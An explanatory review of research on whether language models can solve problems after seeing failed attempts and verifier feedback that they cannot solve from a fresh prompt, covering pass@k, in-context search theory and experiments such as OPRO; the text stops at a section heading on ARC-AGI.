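# Whether language models can solve problems after seeing failed attempts that they cannot solve cold, and how to tell reasoning from enumeration

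## What does it mean to solve a problem cold, and what can failed attempts add?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on its context, the text already in front of it. The same model may therefore answer the same question differently on two occasions, and changing the context changes the probability of every answer. When a model fails at a hard problem, a user can try again in two ways. The user can ask again from a fresh prompt, which holds the problem statement and no earlier attempts, or add the failed attempt to the prompt, together with whatever a checker reported about it. A model that succeeds from the fresh prompt solves the problem *cold*. Adding the failed attempt is called in-context feedback, and it lengthens the prompt without changing the model's weights,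 the numbers that training fixed.

Models sometimes solve a problem with feedback after failing to solve it cold. Establishing that the feedback caused the success is harder than it looks, because the model also got another attempt and might have succeeded without the feedback.

### One small problem and two prompts

Suppose five points, numbered 0 to 4, are joined by the lines 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–0 and 0–2. The task is to paint each point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This is a combinatorial problem because the answer is one arrangement out of a finite set, here 3⁵ = 243 colourings, of which 18 are correct. A verifier, meaning a procedure that checks an answer without help from the model, only needs to compare the colours at the two ends of each line.

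The fresh prompt gives the rules and the six lines. Suppose the model paints points 0 to 4 red, green, red, green, blue. The second prompt then contains the same rules and lines, this failed colouring, and a message that points 0 and 2 share a line and are both red. If the model only crosses off the failed colouring, 242 of the 243 candidates remain. If it concludes that points 0 and 2 must differ, whatever their colours, it rules out 81. If it also notices that points 0, 1 and 2 are all joined to one another, only 54 remain. The message adds no new information, because the line from 0 to 2 was already in the fresh prompt, so a perfect reasoner would not have needed it.

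In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) ran this kind of exchange on 100 graphs of 10 to 17 points, returning each failed colouring to the model for up to 15 further rounds. With three colours, a 17-point graph can be coloured in about 129 million ways, too many to rule out one at a time.

### What fresh attempts can reach

Let *p* be the probability that one fresh attempt is correct. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

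pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.02 | 2% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| *p* = 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 63% |

As a rule of thumb, 1/*p* attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Someone who stops after fifty attempts will probably report that the model can solve the problem in the top row but not the one below it. The two problems differ only in how many attempts a success is likely to take, so saying that a model cannot solve a problem cold means little without saying how many attempts it had.

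*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made pass@k standard, adopting it from earlier work on program generation. Its model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had had the same 28.8% chance of being solved by one sample, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. But the chances varied widely between problems. For three shown in the paper, they were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A benchmark's pass@k is therefore the average of the formula over its problems, and it can't be calculated from the average *p* alone. The value of *p* also depends on the wording of the prompt and on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are. For one of the paper's smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

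Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k by drawing *n* samples, counting the *c* correct ones, and computing the chance that a random choice of *k* of the *n* samples includes at least one correct one. They show that simply putting the observed success rate, *c*/*n*, into the formula for pass@k gives a biased estimate. Their method needs at least *k* samples, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased method can use fewer. A hundred failed attempts therefore can't give an unbiased estimate of pass@10,000.

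Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, raised the share of competitive programming problems that a small model, Gemma-2B, solved from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. They also point out that any model that gives every sequence a nonzero probability will solve every problem if the samples are unlimited. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add that with an astronomical sampling budget, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce correct answers. In the five-point graph example, a random painting has a *p* of 18/243, about 7%, so thirty random paintings include a correct one about 90% of the time. A high pass@k therefore shows that a model can produce correct answers, but not how it finds them.

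A run of failures is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 hard mathematics problems. One run solved 29%, and all 32 together solved 46%. Epoch then gave the model 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and all of them failed. Those 132 failures per problem are strong evidence against a *p* of 0.1. But a problem with *p* = 0.02 would remain unsolved after 132 attempts about 7% of the time, and one with *p* = 0.0001 nearly always would. Epoch concedes that such experiments cannot tell a small chance from none. The result is also specific to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the later GPT-5.4 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, solved 52% of the problems whose solutions its developer had access to and 42% of the rest, roughly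 what GPT-5 had needed 32 runs to reach.

Feedback breaks the independence on which the formula rests. Write *p*₁ for the chance that the first attempt succeeds, *p*₂ for the chance that the second succeeds given that the first failed, and so on. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts becomes

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ).

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this sequential quantity Seq@K and compare it with pass@k at the same number of attempts. Feedback counts as helping only if it raises the chance of success on later attempts above *p*. If one failed attempt and its error message raised the chance on each later attempt from 0.0001 to 0.1, at least one of ten attempts would succeed with probability 61%, nearly the same as for ten thousand fresh attempts.

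### Four explanations for a later success

Suppose a model fails, receives feedback, and succeeds on its eighth attempt. To test why it succeeded, one can give it eight attempts with the same verifier but start each from the original prompt, without the history of earlier attempts. There are four possible explanations for the success, and they do not all predict the same result on this test.

The least interesting explanation is *more draws*. Eight attempts give a model eight chances, and if nothing else is helping, it will succeed just as often without seeing its earlier failures. Many evaluations can't rule this out because they compare a model that retries with one that answers once. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), a code model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 12.2 percentage points over its single-attempt score when it saw its failed programs and their test output, but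 18.3 points when it retried from the original prompt without seeing them. Both conditions allowed up to eight retries. Verma tested only small code models, but a single-attempt baseline fails to account for extra chances at any model size.

If *selection by the verifier* explains the success, removing the history should also make no difference, as long as the verifier stays. Repeated sampling produces a correct answer and the verifier picks it out, though a weak verifier can miss it. When Brown and colleagues increased the samples from 100 to 10,000 on one set of mathematics problems, the share of problems with a correct answer among the samples rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when a majority vote or a learned scoring model picked the answer, the share answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows the effects of both sampling and selection.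 At the 2024 informatics olympiad, where the rules allow 50 submissions per problem, a specialised version of OpenAI's o1 scored 213 points by choosing which candidates to submit. Random choice would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, the model scored 362.

If *new information in the feedback* explains the success, deleting the history should lower the success rate to the level of pass@k, and putting only that information into a fresh prompt should restore it. An experiment by Yen and colleagues fits this account well. They used knowledge-heavy tasks graded against a rubric, a list of required features, and measured the share of requirements missed by the first attempt that the best later attempt met. Independent retries repaired 36.5%, a bare notice of failure 34.4%, and comments from a critic without access to the rubric 36.8%. Comments from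 a critic with access repaired 73.8%. That critic was passing on part of the rubric, which the model could not have worked out with certainty from the question alone.

The remaining explanation is *better inference from the record*, in which the model works out from its failed attempts what went wrong, or at least which approach to drop. If so, deleting the attempts should lower success, and a list of the facts in the feedback should not fully restore it. The clearest evidence comes from feedback that contains almost no facts. On two sets of programming exercises, Yen and colleagues told models only that their code had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher over five attempts with this feedback than over five fresh attempts. For two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the difference was at most 3.3 points. The feedback contained too little information to give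 away the solution, so Sonnet must have gained something from its own failed code. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) prove in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* that the gain can be very large for models that can locate their early mistakes.

Deleting the history measures only its net effect, which can be negative. In Verma's experiment, retries without the history beat retries with it by 6.1 points. Deletion also removes several things at once, so other designs test them separately. Verma started with no history, then added the failed program with a notice of failure that gave no details, then the test output, and then an instruction to diagnose the fault in prose. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) describes a narrower test, which holds the current draft and the verifier's report fixed and varies only the earlier dialogue. Other methods delete failed attempts as part of their normal operation.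 In one that *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys, the model discards its wrong solution but keeps the information in the form of a hint, from which it restarts.

### Kinds of feedback

The explanations are easier to separate if we know what the feedback contained. With a *bare verdict*, the model learns only that its attempt failed. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), the whole message is "The answer is wrong!" In the five-point example, a bare verdict rules out one of the 243 colourings.

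A *score* adds information about how far off the attempt was. If the verifier reports one faulty line, a small repair looks worth trying, and exactly one of the ten ways to repaint a single point works. Scores suit problems where answers can be better or worse, such as finding a short tour. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called OPRO that shows the model its past solutions with their scores and asks for an improvement.

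An *error message* reports what happened when a program ran, such as a crash or a failed test with the expected value. It can only report faults that produce a visible failure. Peran and colleagues note that when models translate a practical problem into equations for a solver, error messages address only 21–31% of the failures. In the rest, the code runs without errors but solves the wrong problem.

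A *located error* identifies where an attempt is wrong. For example, "Points 0 and 2 are both red" cuts the ten single repaintings to four. *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026) compares levels of detail in feedback to models that write database queries. Accuracy on two benchmarks was 61.0% and 90.7% when the feedback marked the whole query right or wrong, and 64.7% and 92.5% when it gave partial detail about the kind of error. Pointing to the faulty part of the query did better still, but took slightly more rounds of revision.

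A *hint* includes information about how to fix an error, not just what the error is, and the most explicit hints reveal the answer. One of the message types in *Critique-GRPO* (2025) includes the correct answer, so a correct reply to it is little evidence that the model can solve the problem.

The *model's own critique* can take any of these forms, but nothing guarantees that it is true. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) found that when ChatGPT reviewed its own mathematics, it judged that everything looked good in 94% of cases. The label "self-generated" is misleading in *Feedback Friction*, where the model under test writes the critiques but sees the correct answer while doing so. A page of self-criticism may be less reliable than a bare verdict from a sound verifier, even though it contains more detail.

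### From chain of thought to reasoning models

Letting a model work on its own text is a recent practice. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used eight worked examples in the prompt to get large models to write out intermediate steps before answering. This more than doubled the largest models' success rate on a set of school word problems, but the method had no step for revisiting mistakes. Two papers from March 2023 added one. In Self-Refine, the same model drafts, criticises and revises, with all earlier drafts and criticisms kept in the prompt. Madaan and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 points over seven tasks, but almost none in mathematics. In *Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), the model turned a verdict or score into a short written lesson for its next trial. Accuracy on a set of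 encyclopedia questions rose by 20 points, while plain retries solved none of the questions that had failed the first time. Both systems used a separate program to run the cycle of attempts and feedback. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, models have learned through reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct results) to do much of this themselves, noticing errors and changing approach within a single chain of thought. Wolf and colleagues find the same behaviour in DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 and call it in-context search. A single cold attempt by such a model may contain a dozen failed ones, so a fair comparison has to count tokens as well as attempts.

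## When should a record of failures help in theory?

A failed attempt is useful to the extent that it rules out other attempts the model might make. Wolf and colleagues formalize this idea mathematically as in-context search, in which a language model makes one attempt after another with all its earlier failures in view. In their analysis, the number of attempts the model needs before one succeeds depends mostly on how early in a failed attempt it can find its mistake.

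### Attempts as paths in a tree

In this theory, an attempt is a sequence of *n* reasoning steps. A step is a unit of meaning, such as one line of algebra, and may be many tokens long. At each point the language model chooses among at most *W* next steps, so the possible attempts form a tree. The problem statement is the root, every partial attempt (a *prefix*) is a branching point, and every complete attempt is a path from the root to a tip. In the simplest case, exactly one path is correct.

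Before seeing any failures, the model assigns some probability to every path. This distribution is its prior, and each fresh attempt is a new sample from it. If the model's chance of choosing correctly is at most *p* at each step, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is at most *p*ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows.

After a failure the model reflects, which here means that it rereads the attempt and marks one step as invalid. The mark changes the next attempt through the step's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the total over all the options. For a step *a* that follows the prefix *h*, the new logit is

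ℓ(*a* | *h*) = ℓ₀(*a* | *h*) − η · *N*(*h*, *a*),

where ℓ₀ is the original logit, *N* counts the marks that this step has received after this prefix, and η is a positive number. Each mark multiplies the step's odds against its rivals by e^(−η). With η = 0.5, a step that starts level with three rivals, at 25%, falls to 17% after one mark and to 0.2% after ten. The equation describes how reading the record is supposed to shift the model's choices.

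Marking a step makes every path through it less likely, however many there are, but doesn't change the logits of any earlier step. Most of the results follow from these two properties.

### Ten steps with four options each

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each step offers four options, and only one path is correct. This gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible paths. A model that picks each option with equal probability succeeds about once in that many fresh attempts.

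The table shows what happens under four kinds of feedback when the model keeps a perfect record of its failures and draws only from paths it has not yet excluded.

| What the model learns from a failure | Paths removed if the first step was wrong | Most failures before a success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No limit |
| The attempt failed | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| The sixth step was wrong (or the earliest wrong step, if later) | 256 | 4,107 |
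| The earliest wrong step | 262,144 | 30 |

A verdict alone rules out one path, which at best halves the average number of attempts. Marking the first wrong step rules out every path that begins with the same steps up to that point, which is a quarter of the tree if the error is at step one. Each failure then removes one of the three wrong options at one of the ten steps along the correct path, so at most 30 failures can precede a success. If the model also keeps the steps before the mark, which perfect marking shows to be right, the average is 15 failures.

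The third row comes from the same sort of count. The first six steps can be taken in 4,096 ways, and the model may have to fail with all but one of them before it stops going wrong there. The last four steps add at most twelve more failures. Four thousand failures is far fewer than a million, but that number grows exponentially with the length of the problem, whereas 30 grows in proportion to it.

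### Late marks, mistaken encouragement and early marks

Proposition 4.1 of Wolf and colleagues generalises the third row. It assumes that reflection marks only steps in the second half of an attempt until it has eliminated every wrong step there, and that every wrong prefix in the first half leads to at least two options. The probability of a correct first step then keeps its initial value throughout the first 2^(*n*/2) failures, which is 32 attempts for ten steps and about 10¹⁵ for a hundred. The proof is that a mark lowers only the logit of the step it falls on, so the first step's logit cannot change until that step is marked. Before marking a wrong first step, reflection must mark all the wrong late steps that follow from it, and there are at least 2^(*n*/2) of them.

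This result depends on the update rule as much as on the feedback. A person who saw four hundred attempts fail after the same opening would begin to suspect the opening, even if every mark fell near the end. The rule does not allow this inference from late steps to early ones. Wolf and colleagues accept that a real model may compensate with a smarter update, so the proposition shows what late feedback does to a model that does not make the inference.

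Proposition 4.2 covers the opposite case, in which the model raises the logit of a step it wrongly believes to be correct. The chance of a correct solution then strictly falls. With four equally likely options and η = 0.5, encouraging one wrong option cuts the right one from 25% to 21.5%. Wolf and colleagues conclude that eliminating wrong steps is more robust than reinforcing right ones. The better reason to prefer elimination is that every failed attempt must contain a wrong step, while only a solution guarantees that a promising step is right. The size of a single mistake is not the reason, because wrongly marking the right option as invalid does more harm, cutting its chance to 17%.

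The positive result is Theorem 4.3. Suppose that when an attempt fails, reflection marks its earliest wrong step with probability at least *p*ᵣ, once the same error has already occurred in *m* failed attempts. Suppose also that after any correct prefix the model gives at least probability γ to a correct next step. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model finds a correct solution within

*T* = Õ( *nWm* + (*nW* / *p*ᵣη) · log(1/γ) + (1/*p*ᵣ²) · log(1/δ) )

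attempts, where Õ hides only logarithmic factors. The number of attempts is polynomial in *n* and *W*, although fresh sampling may need exponentially many.

The argument resembles the count that gave 30. Every failed attempt leaves the correct path at one of at most *nW* exits. Each exit must be marked about log(1/γ)/η times before the model practically never takes it again. The factor 1/*p*ᵣ allows for failures in which reflection misses the earliest error, the term *nWm* allows for errors that have not yet occurred often enough for reflection to recognise them, and the last term allows for bad luck.

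The theorem still holds with some bad feedback, but the bound gets larger. If reflection marks each correct step wrongly at most *d* times, the bound grows in proportion to *d*. If it marks errors up to Δ steps late, the main term grows by a factor of 1 + *W* + … + *W*^Δ. With four options, that factor is 21 for a delay of two steps and 1,365 for a delay of five. This extension also assumes that once the model has used up the options below a wrong step, it marks the step itself. The bound also rises with the number of correct solutions, although more solutions should make a problem easier, because it is a worst-case count of the exits from every correct path. It therefore doesn't predict how long a search will take.

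### What the theorem takes for granted

*The correct step must already have some probability.* Wolf and colleagues call this γ-local support. Marks only move probability from wrong steps to other steps, so a step that starts at zero stays at zero after any number of failures. A small starting probability seems to be enough. Suppose the right step has a probability of 0.1% and a single wrong alternative has the rest. Fresh sampling needs about a thousand tries to find the right step. With η = 0.5, fourteen marks on the wrong alternative raise the right step to 52%. If the right step were another thousand times rarer, reaching that level would take only about fourteen more marks.

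That example has only one wrong option to suppress, however. If a thousand options are equally likely, γ is again 0.1%, but the model may have to eliminate 999 of them one by one, which increases the bound's factor *W*. A record of failures therefore helps most when the model puts most of its probability on a few wrong options, and much less when the probability is spread evenly over many. For steps written in ordinary language, nobody knows how large *W* is.

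*The model must be able to find the earliest wrong step.* Wolf and colleagues argue that diagnosing a failed chain is much simpler than finding a solution among exponentially many candidates. This is clearly true for arithmetic slips, but in a combinatorial problem the earliest wrong step may break no rule. Suppose that in the five-point graph from the previous section, point 0 is painted red, point 1 green and point 3 blue. No line joins two points of the same colour, yet point 2 shares a line with all three and has no colour left. The wrong step was painting point 3 blue, but a checker that looks for clashes will report a line at point 2. To identify the wrong step, the model has to work out that a legal partial colouring cannot be legally completed, which on large graphs can be as hard as the original problem.

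*The model must respond to its own marks.* It has to lower the probability of a marked step and never resume from a prefix that contains one. It need not follow the equation exactly. Wolf and colleagues prove that a model which imitates an efficient search closely enough at each step succeeds nearly as often as the search does. They also derive the update rule as the best response to noisy reflection. If a mark falls on a wrong step with probability *c*, greater than one half, the ideal η is log(*c*/(1 − *c*)). For *c* = 0.75, each mark should cut the step's odds to a third, while marks no more accurate than a coin toss should leave the odds unchanged.

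The theorem also treats the search as finished once the model samples a correct path. A person or program has to recognise that the path is correct, so outside mathematics the result depends on having a sound verifier.

### Tests on trees and on small models

Wolf and colleagues first simulated the theory on random trees with three options per step and η = 0.5. As the trees deepened, fresh sampling needed exponentially more attempts, but sequential sampling with early marks did not. When they restricted the marks to the second half of each path, the number of attempts grew exponentially again. The simulation confirms the mathematics, but it is not evidence about language models, because a program supplied the marks and applied the updates.

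To test whether a model can supply the marks, the experimenters gave Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, worked solutions that each contained one planted error. Some were chains of arithmetic operations, and others solved a linear equation by merging its terms one pair at a time. Every calculation after the error was correct but carried the wrong value forward, and the model had to name the earliest wrong step. It often named exactly that step, and a small share of its answers named later ones. The theorem needs this pattern, but the test was easy. The planted error was a false calculation that the model could check directly, and it was clear from the task that there was one to find. The test did not include dead ends like those in graph colouring.

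In a second experiment, Wolf and colleagues looked for signs of search in models that reason at length. The problems came from AIME 2025, a 30-question American school mathematics competition. The main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They cut each chain of thought about every thousand tokens, told the model to answer immediately, and repeated this a hundred times at each cut. The share of correct answers estimates the probability the model gives to the right solution at that point.

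In chains that ended correctly, this share usually rose towards 100% in several steps, with occasional reversals. In chains that failed, it stayed low and fluctuated. Part of this contrast is guaranteed, because a chain that ends in the right answer has to finish near 100% whatever mechanism produced it. The changes around self-corrections, which the researchers located by words such as "Wait", test the theory more directly. Most were small, some were negative, and a few were large gains. This pattern is consistent with probability moving between rival continuations, but also with a model that occasionally finds a better approach for reasons unrelated to its earlier mistakes.

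In a variant closer to the theory's separate rounds, the researchers made the model commit to an answer, then restarted its reasoning with "Wait" and measured the success rate again after every revision. In some chains the rate rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while in others it did not change or fell. The researchers note that the model may have used the extra tokens to keep solving the problem as well as to diagnose the previous attempt. No version of the experiment removed the failed attempts while keeping everything else the same, so the experiment cannot show that the record caused the gains.

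Models depart most clearly from the theory when they break its rule against resuming from a discredited prefix. Among failed AIME chains, the researchers counted how many returned repeatedly to a prefix that the model had already rejected. When the model always chose the most likely token, 83% of the failed chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model contained such a loop, compared with 52% for a 7-billion version and 44% for a 14-billion one. With some randomness in the choice of tokens, the shares were 48%, 38% and 28%. Bigger models looped less, and today's leading models are far bigger than these, so the problem may have shrunk. But the loops did not necessarily cause the failures, and some of these models may have looped because they had no better approach available.

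Together, the experiments make the theory's ingredients plausible in small models. But they don't measure *p*ᵣ, η or γ on any hard problem, and without those values the theorem can't predict how many attempts a real model will need.

### Removing the failures instead of keeping them

The tree comes from an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025), which reaches a similar guarantee without any record of failures. The paper describes a "diligent learner" that searches depth-first. It extends one line of reasoning until it succeeds, and if it gets stuck, it jumps back to an earlier step and tries again from there.

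The running example is a proof that no coprime positive whole numbers satisfy *a*² + *b*² = 6*c*². The search first tries to show that one side is always larger. One case reaches a dead end, so the search returns to the start. It then compares remainders after division by 2, finds no contradiction, and goes back only to the choice of divisor. Dividing by 3 works because 6*c*² is always divisible by 3 and, for coprime numbers, *a*² + *b*² never is.

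The length of the jump matters here for the same reason that early marks matter to Wolf and colleagues. The depth-first version of Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method, always retreats by a single step, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that it can need exponentially many steps on some problems. They instead train their learner to return to the last correct step. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) puts this idea into practice with Pyligent, a system that turns successful and failed branches into training examples and measures whether the model jumps back to a prefix it can still repair.

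The two theories differ in what the model sees after a jump. The diligent learner's context contains only the path from the root to the current step, without the abandoned branch. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua advise against showing the whole tree, because a context full of failures differs from the contexts the model was trained on and may make it perform worse. Other researchers have since measured this kind of harm when failures are left in the context.

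Forgetting has a drawback too, because a model that can't see its failures may repeat them. If a correct next step has probability γ, the diligent learner makes up to about log(*T*/δ)/γ tries at every step, where *T* is the maximum length of a chain. For the ten-step example with δ = 0.01, the bound is 308 backtracks, compared with 30 failures for a model that never repeats a marked step. If γ drops to 0.1%, the bound rises to about 78,000. Under Wolf and colleagues' assumptions, the number of tries grows only with log(1/γ).

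In return, their theorem requires a model that can read a long record and respond to it correctly. The diligent learner needs much more reliable diagnosis. In the ten-step example, its basic guarantee allows a wrong jump on only about one failed chain in 9,600, although Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that it can tolerate more of the jumps that don't go back far enough. So keeping the record makes sense for a model whose diagnoses are often late but which uses what it reads well, and deleting it makes sense for one that diagnoses reliably but uses a long record poorly.

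### Combining several flawed answers

Besides marking errors in old attempts, a model can read several of them and write a new answer that draws on all of them. In *Algorithmic Thinking Theory*, Bateni, Lattanzi and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of synthesis by treating each earlier solution only as right or wrong. They assume that the chance of the next solution being right depends only on how many solutions are in the context and whether at least one of them is correct.

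In the simplest version, the chance is *p* when every solution in the context is wrong and a higher value *q* when at least one of up to *k* solutions is right. If each solution in the context is independently correct with probability *x*, the new one is correct with probability

*q* − (*q* − *p*)(1 − *x*)^*k*,

since (1 − *x*)^*k* is the chance that all *k* are wrong. Take *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.8 and *k* = 5. Fresh answers are right 10% of the time. Answers that combine five fresh ones are right 39% of the time, answers that combine five of those 74%, and one more round reaches 80%, which is practically the ceiling. This takes 156 calls to the model. A verifier would almost certainly have found a correct answer among the first 125, so the method is valuable mainly where no verifier exists.

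Bateni and colleagues tested the premises with Gemini 2.5 Pro on two AIME 2025 questions that it seldom got right. With one correct solution in the context, accuracy fell as they added wrong ones, up to twelve. When they gave the model five of its own sampled solutions, its average accuracy rose about 40% above its unaided rate. They take this as a sign that the model is good at recognising a correct solution, which is a different skill from learning from a wrong one.

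In every special case that Bateni and colleagues work out, a context containing only failures never helps. In the simplest version, it leaves the chance of a correct answer at *p*, and in two more realistic versions, where accuracy falls as the context grows, it reduces that chance to zero. In those two versions, a model that reads only its most recent answers ends up certain to fail, because sooner or later all of them are wrong and it never recovers. The theory's main omission, which they acknowledge, is that a solution can't be partly right, so two flawed proofs can't each supply the half that the other lacks. The theory therefore can't account for a success that follows an unbroken run of failures. But it does suggest checking, when there is no verifier, whether the model succeeded by recognising a correct answer among the earlier ones.

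### Does the base model already contain the right steps?

Evidence about training bears on the support assumption. Yue and colleagues compared the pass@k of base models with that of the same models after reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, at many values of *k*. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained counterpart.

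Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school-mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. On the 2024 AIME, the problems the trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve. They conclude that the training makes existing lines of reasoning more likely and adds no new ones.

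Wolf and colleagues cite this as evidence that support matters, and it fits. If training redistributes probability among paths that the base model already has, then a search that redistributes probability within the context should face the same limit. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend the range of problems solved in Yue and colleagues' experiments. This also fits, because training on the teacher's text can raise the probability of steps that the student would almost never have taken.

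The fit is looser in one respect, because local support is a very weak condition. In the ten-step example, every correct step has a probability of 25%, which is ample support, yet a run of 1,024 fresh attempts would find the solution only about one time in a thousand. A problem that the base model never solves in 1,024 attempts may therefore still satisfy this condition, and efficient in-context search ought to solve such problems. If reinforcement learning had taught the models in this study to search as the theorem describes, they should have solved many problems that their base models could not, but they solved almost none.

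Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's explanation is that in this kind of training the model learns from the difference between successful and unsuccessful samples, so it learns nothing from a problem on which every sample fails. Yue and colleagues drew eight samples per problem in their controlled comparisons of training methods. With eight samples, a problem with a success rate of one in a thousand would have produced a correct one less than 1% of the time. A success probability that is large enough for the theorem can therefore be much too small for the training that is supposed to create the search.

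Yue and colleagues tested models that are small by today's standards, and they leave open whether more training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that curriculum training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. An earlier assessment, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), found good public evidence that in-context search makes problem-solving more efficient, but only weak evidence that it solves classes of problems that models could not solve before. With the largest token budgets, a majority vote over separate attempts could still outperform in-context search, although it used more compute.

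## Have models solved problems this way that many fresh attempts did not?

A run of failed fresh attempts limits how large *p*, the chance of success on one attempt, can plausibly be, though it cannot show that *p* is zero. Suppose a value of *p* is ruled out if it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Then three failures rule out a *p* above 63%, and the limit falls to 45% after five failures, 2.3% after 128, and 0.03% after 10,000. For long runs of *n* failures, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

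In several well-known demonstrations, the model writes the answer itself, unlike in evolutionary program search, where it writes a program that searches for the answer. The number of fresh attempts these demonstrations use as a baseline ranges from none to 128.

### Improving a tour from past scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of the feedback loop, called OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting). One of its test problems was the travelling-salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. A program scores five random tours and puts them in the prompt. The model then proposes up to eight new tours, the program scores those and adds them to the record, and the cycle repeats.

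Take five points arranged like the outline of a house: 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (40, 0), 2 at (40, 30), 3 at (20, 45) and 4 at (0, 30). An OPRO prompt for them has three parts:

1. The problem: the coordinates, and the rule that a tour visits every point once and returns to its start.
2. Past tours, worst first: 0-2-4-1-3, length 238; 0-2-3-1-4, length 204; 0-1-4-3-2, length 190.
3. The request: a new tour that is shorter than all of these.

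In the best of the three tours, the line from 1 to 4 crosses the line from 2 to 0. Reversing the order of points 4, 3 and 2 removes the crossing and gives the shortest tour, 0-1-2-3-4, with a length of 150. A model can make this change without learning anything from the two worse tours. It could also trace the outline of the house from the coordinates alone.

Yang and colleagues tried five random problems at each of four sizes. The table compares GPT-4, the best of their three models, with farthest insertion, a simple hand-written rule that builds a tour one point at a time.

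| Points | Possible tours | Solved by GPT-4 | Average steps when solved | GPT-4's excess length | Farthest insertion's excess length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 5 of 5 | 9.6 | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 4.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 of 5 | 58.5 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2 of 5 | 195.5 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 3.0 × 10⁶² | 0 of 5 | – | 11.0% | 9.8% |

The other two models did much worse on 50 points, where their tours were 133% and 220% longer than the shortest.

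With ten points, GPT-4 found the best of 181,440 tours after proposing fewer than 80 on average, so it was not guessing uniformly at random. But Yang and colleagues made no fresh attempts for comparison, such as asking GPT-4 for 80 tours from a fresh prompt, so the results can't show that it needed the record of earlier tours.

In one of two more informative experiments in the same paper, the model had to find the slope and intercept of a hidden line. The prompt withheld the data points and showed only past guesses with their scores. The task was built to require this feedback, since a cold model could only guess. GPT-4 used it well. When the error fell steadily over the guesses (8, 7), (8, 6) and (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models to try (8, 4) next. This is a clear case of success through feedback, but the feedback supplied new information.

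In the other experiment, a version of Google's PaLM 2 wrote instructions to help a second model with school mathematics. This time there was a baseline of fresh attempts, 50 instructions that the model wrote in a single step. None beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8% on the test questions. The loop reached 76.3% by its fifth step, after at most 40 instructions. On a set of questions about sport, the single step scored 80.0% and the loop 84.5%. The loop did better with fewer proposals, which is good evidence that the scored record improved them. But an instruction is only better or worse, so the experiment did not test whether the loop could solve a problem that fresh attempts could not.

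In their survey, Peran and colleagues still put the limit of direct prompting at about 20 variables. They also report that a seven-billion-parameter model trained on such tasks comes within 1–8% of the optimum on seven types of NP-hard problem (problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as they grow). That model goes directly from a problem description to a solution, so one model may be able to solve cold a problem that another solves only through a long loop.

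### Sampling and revision together on ARC-AGI

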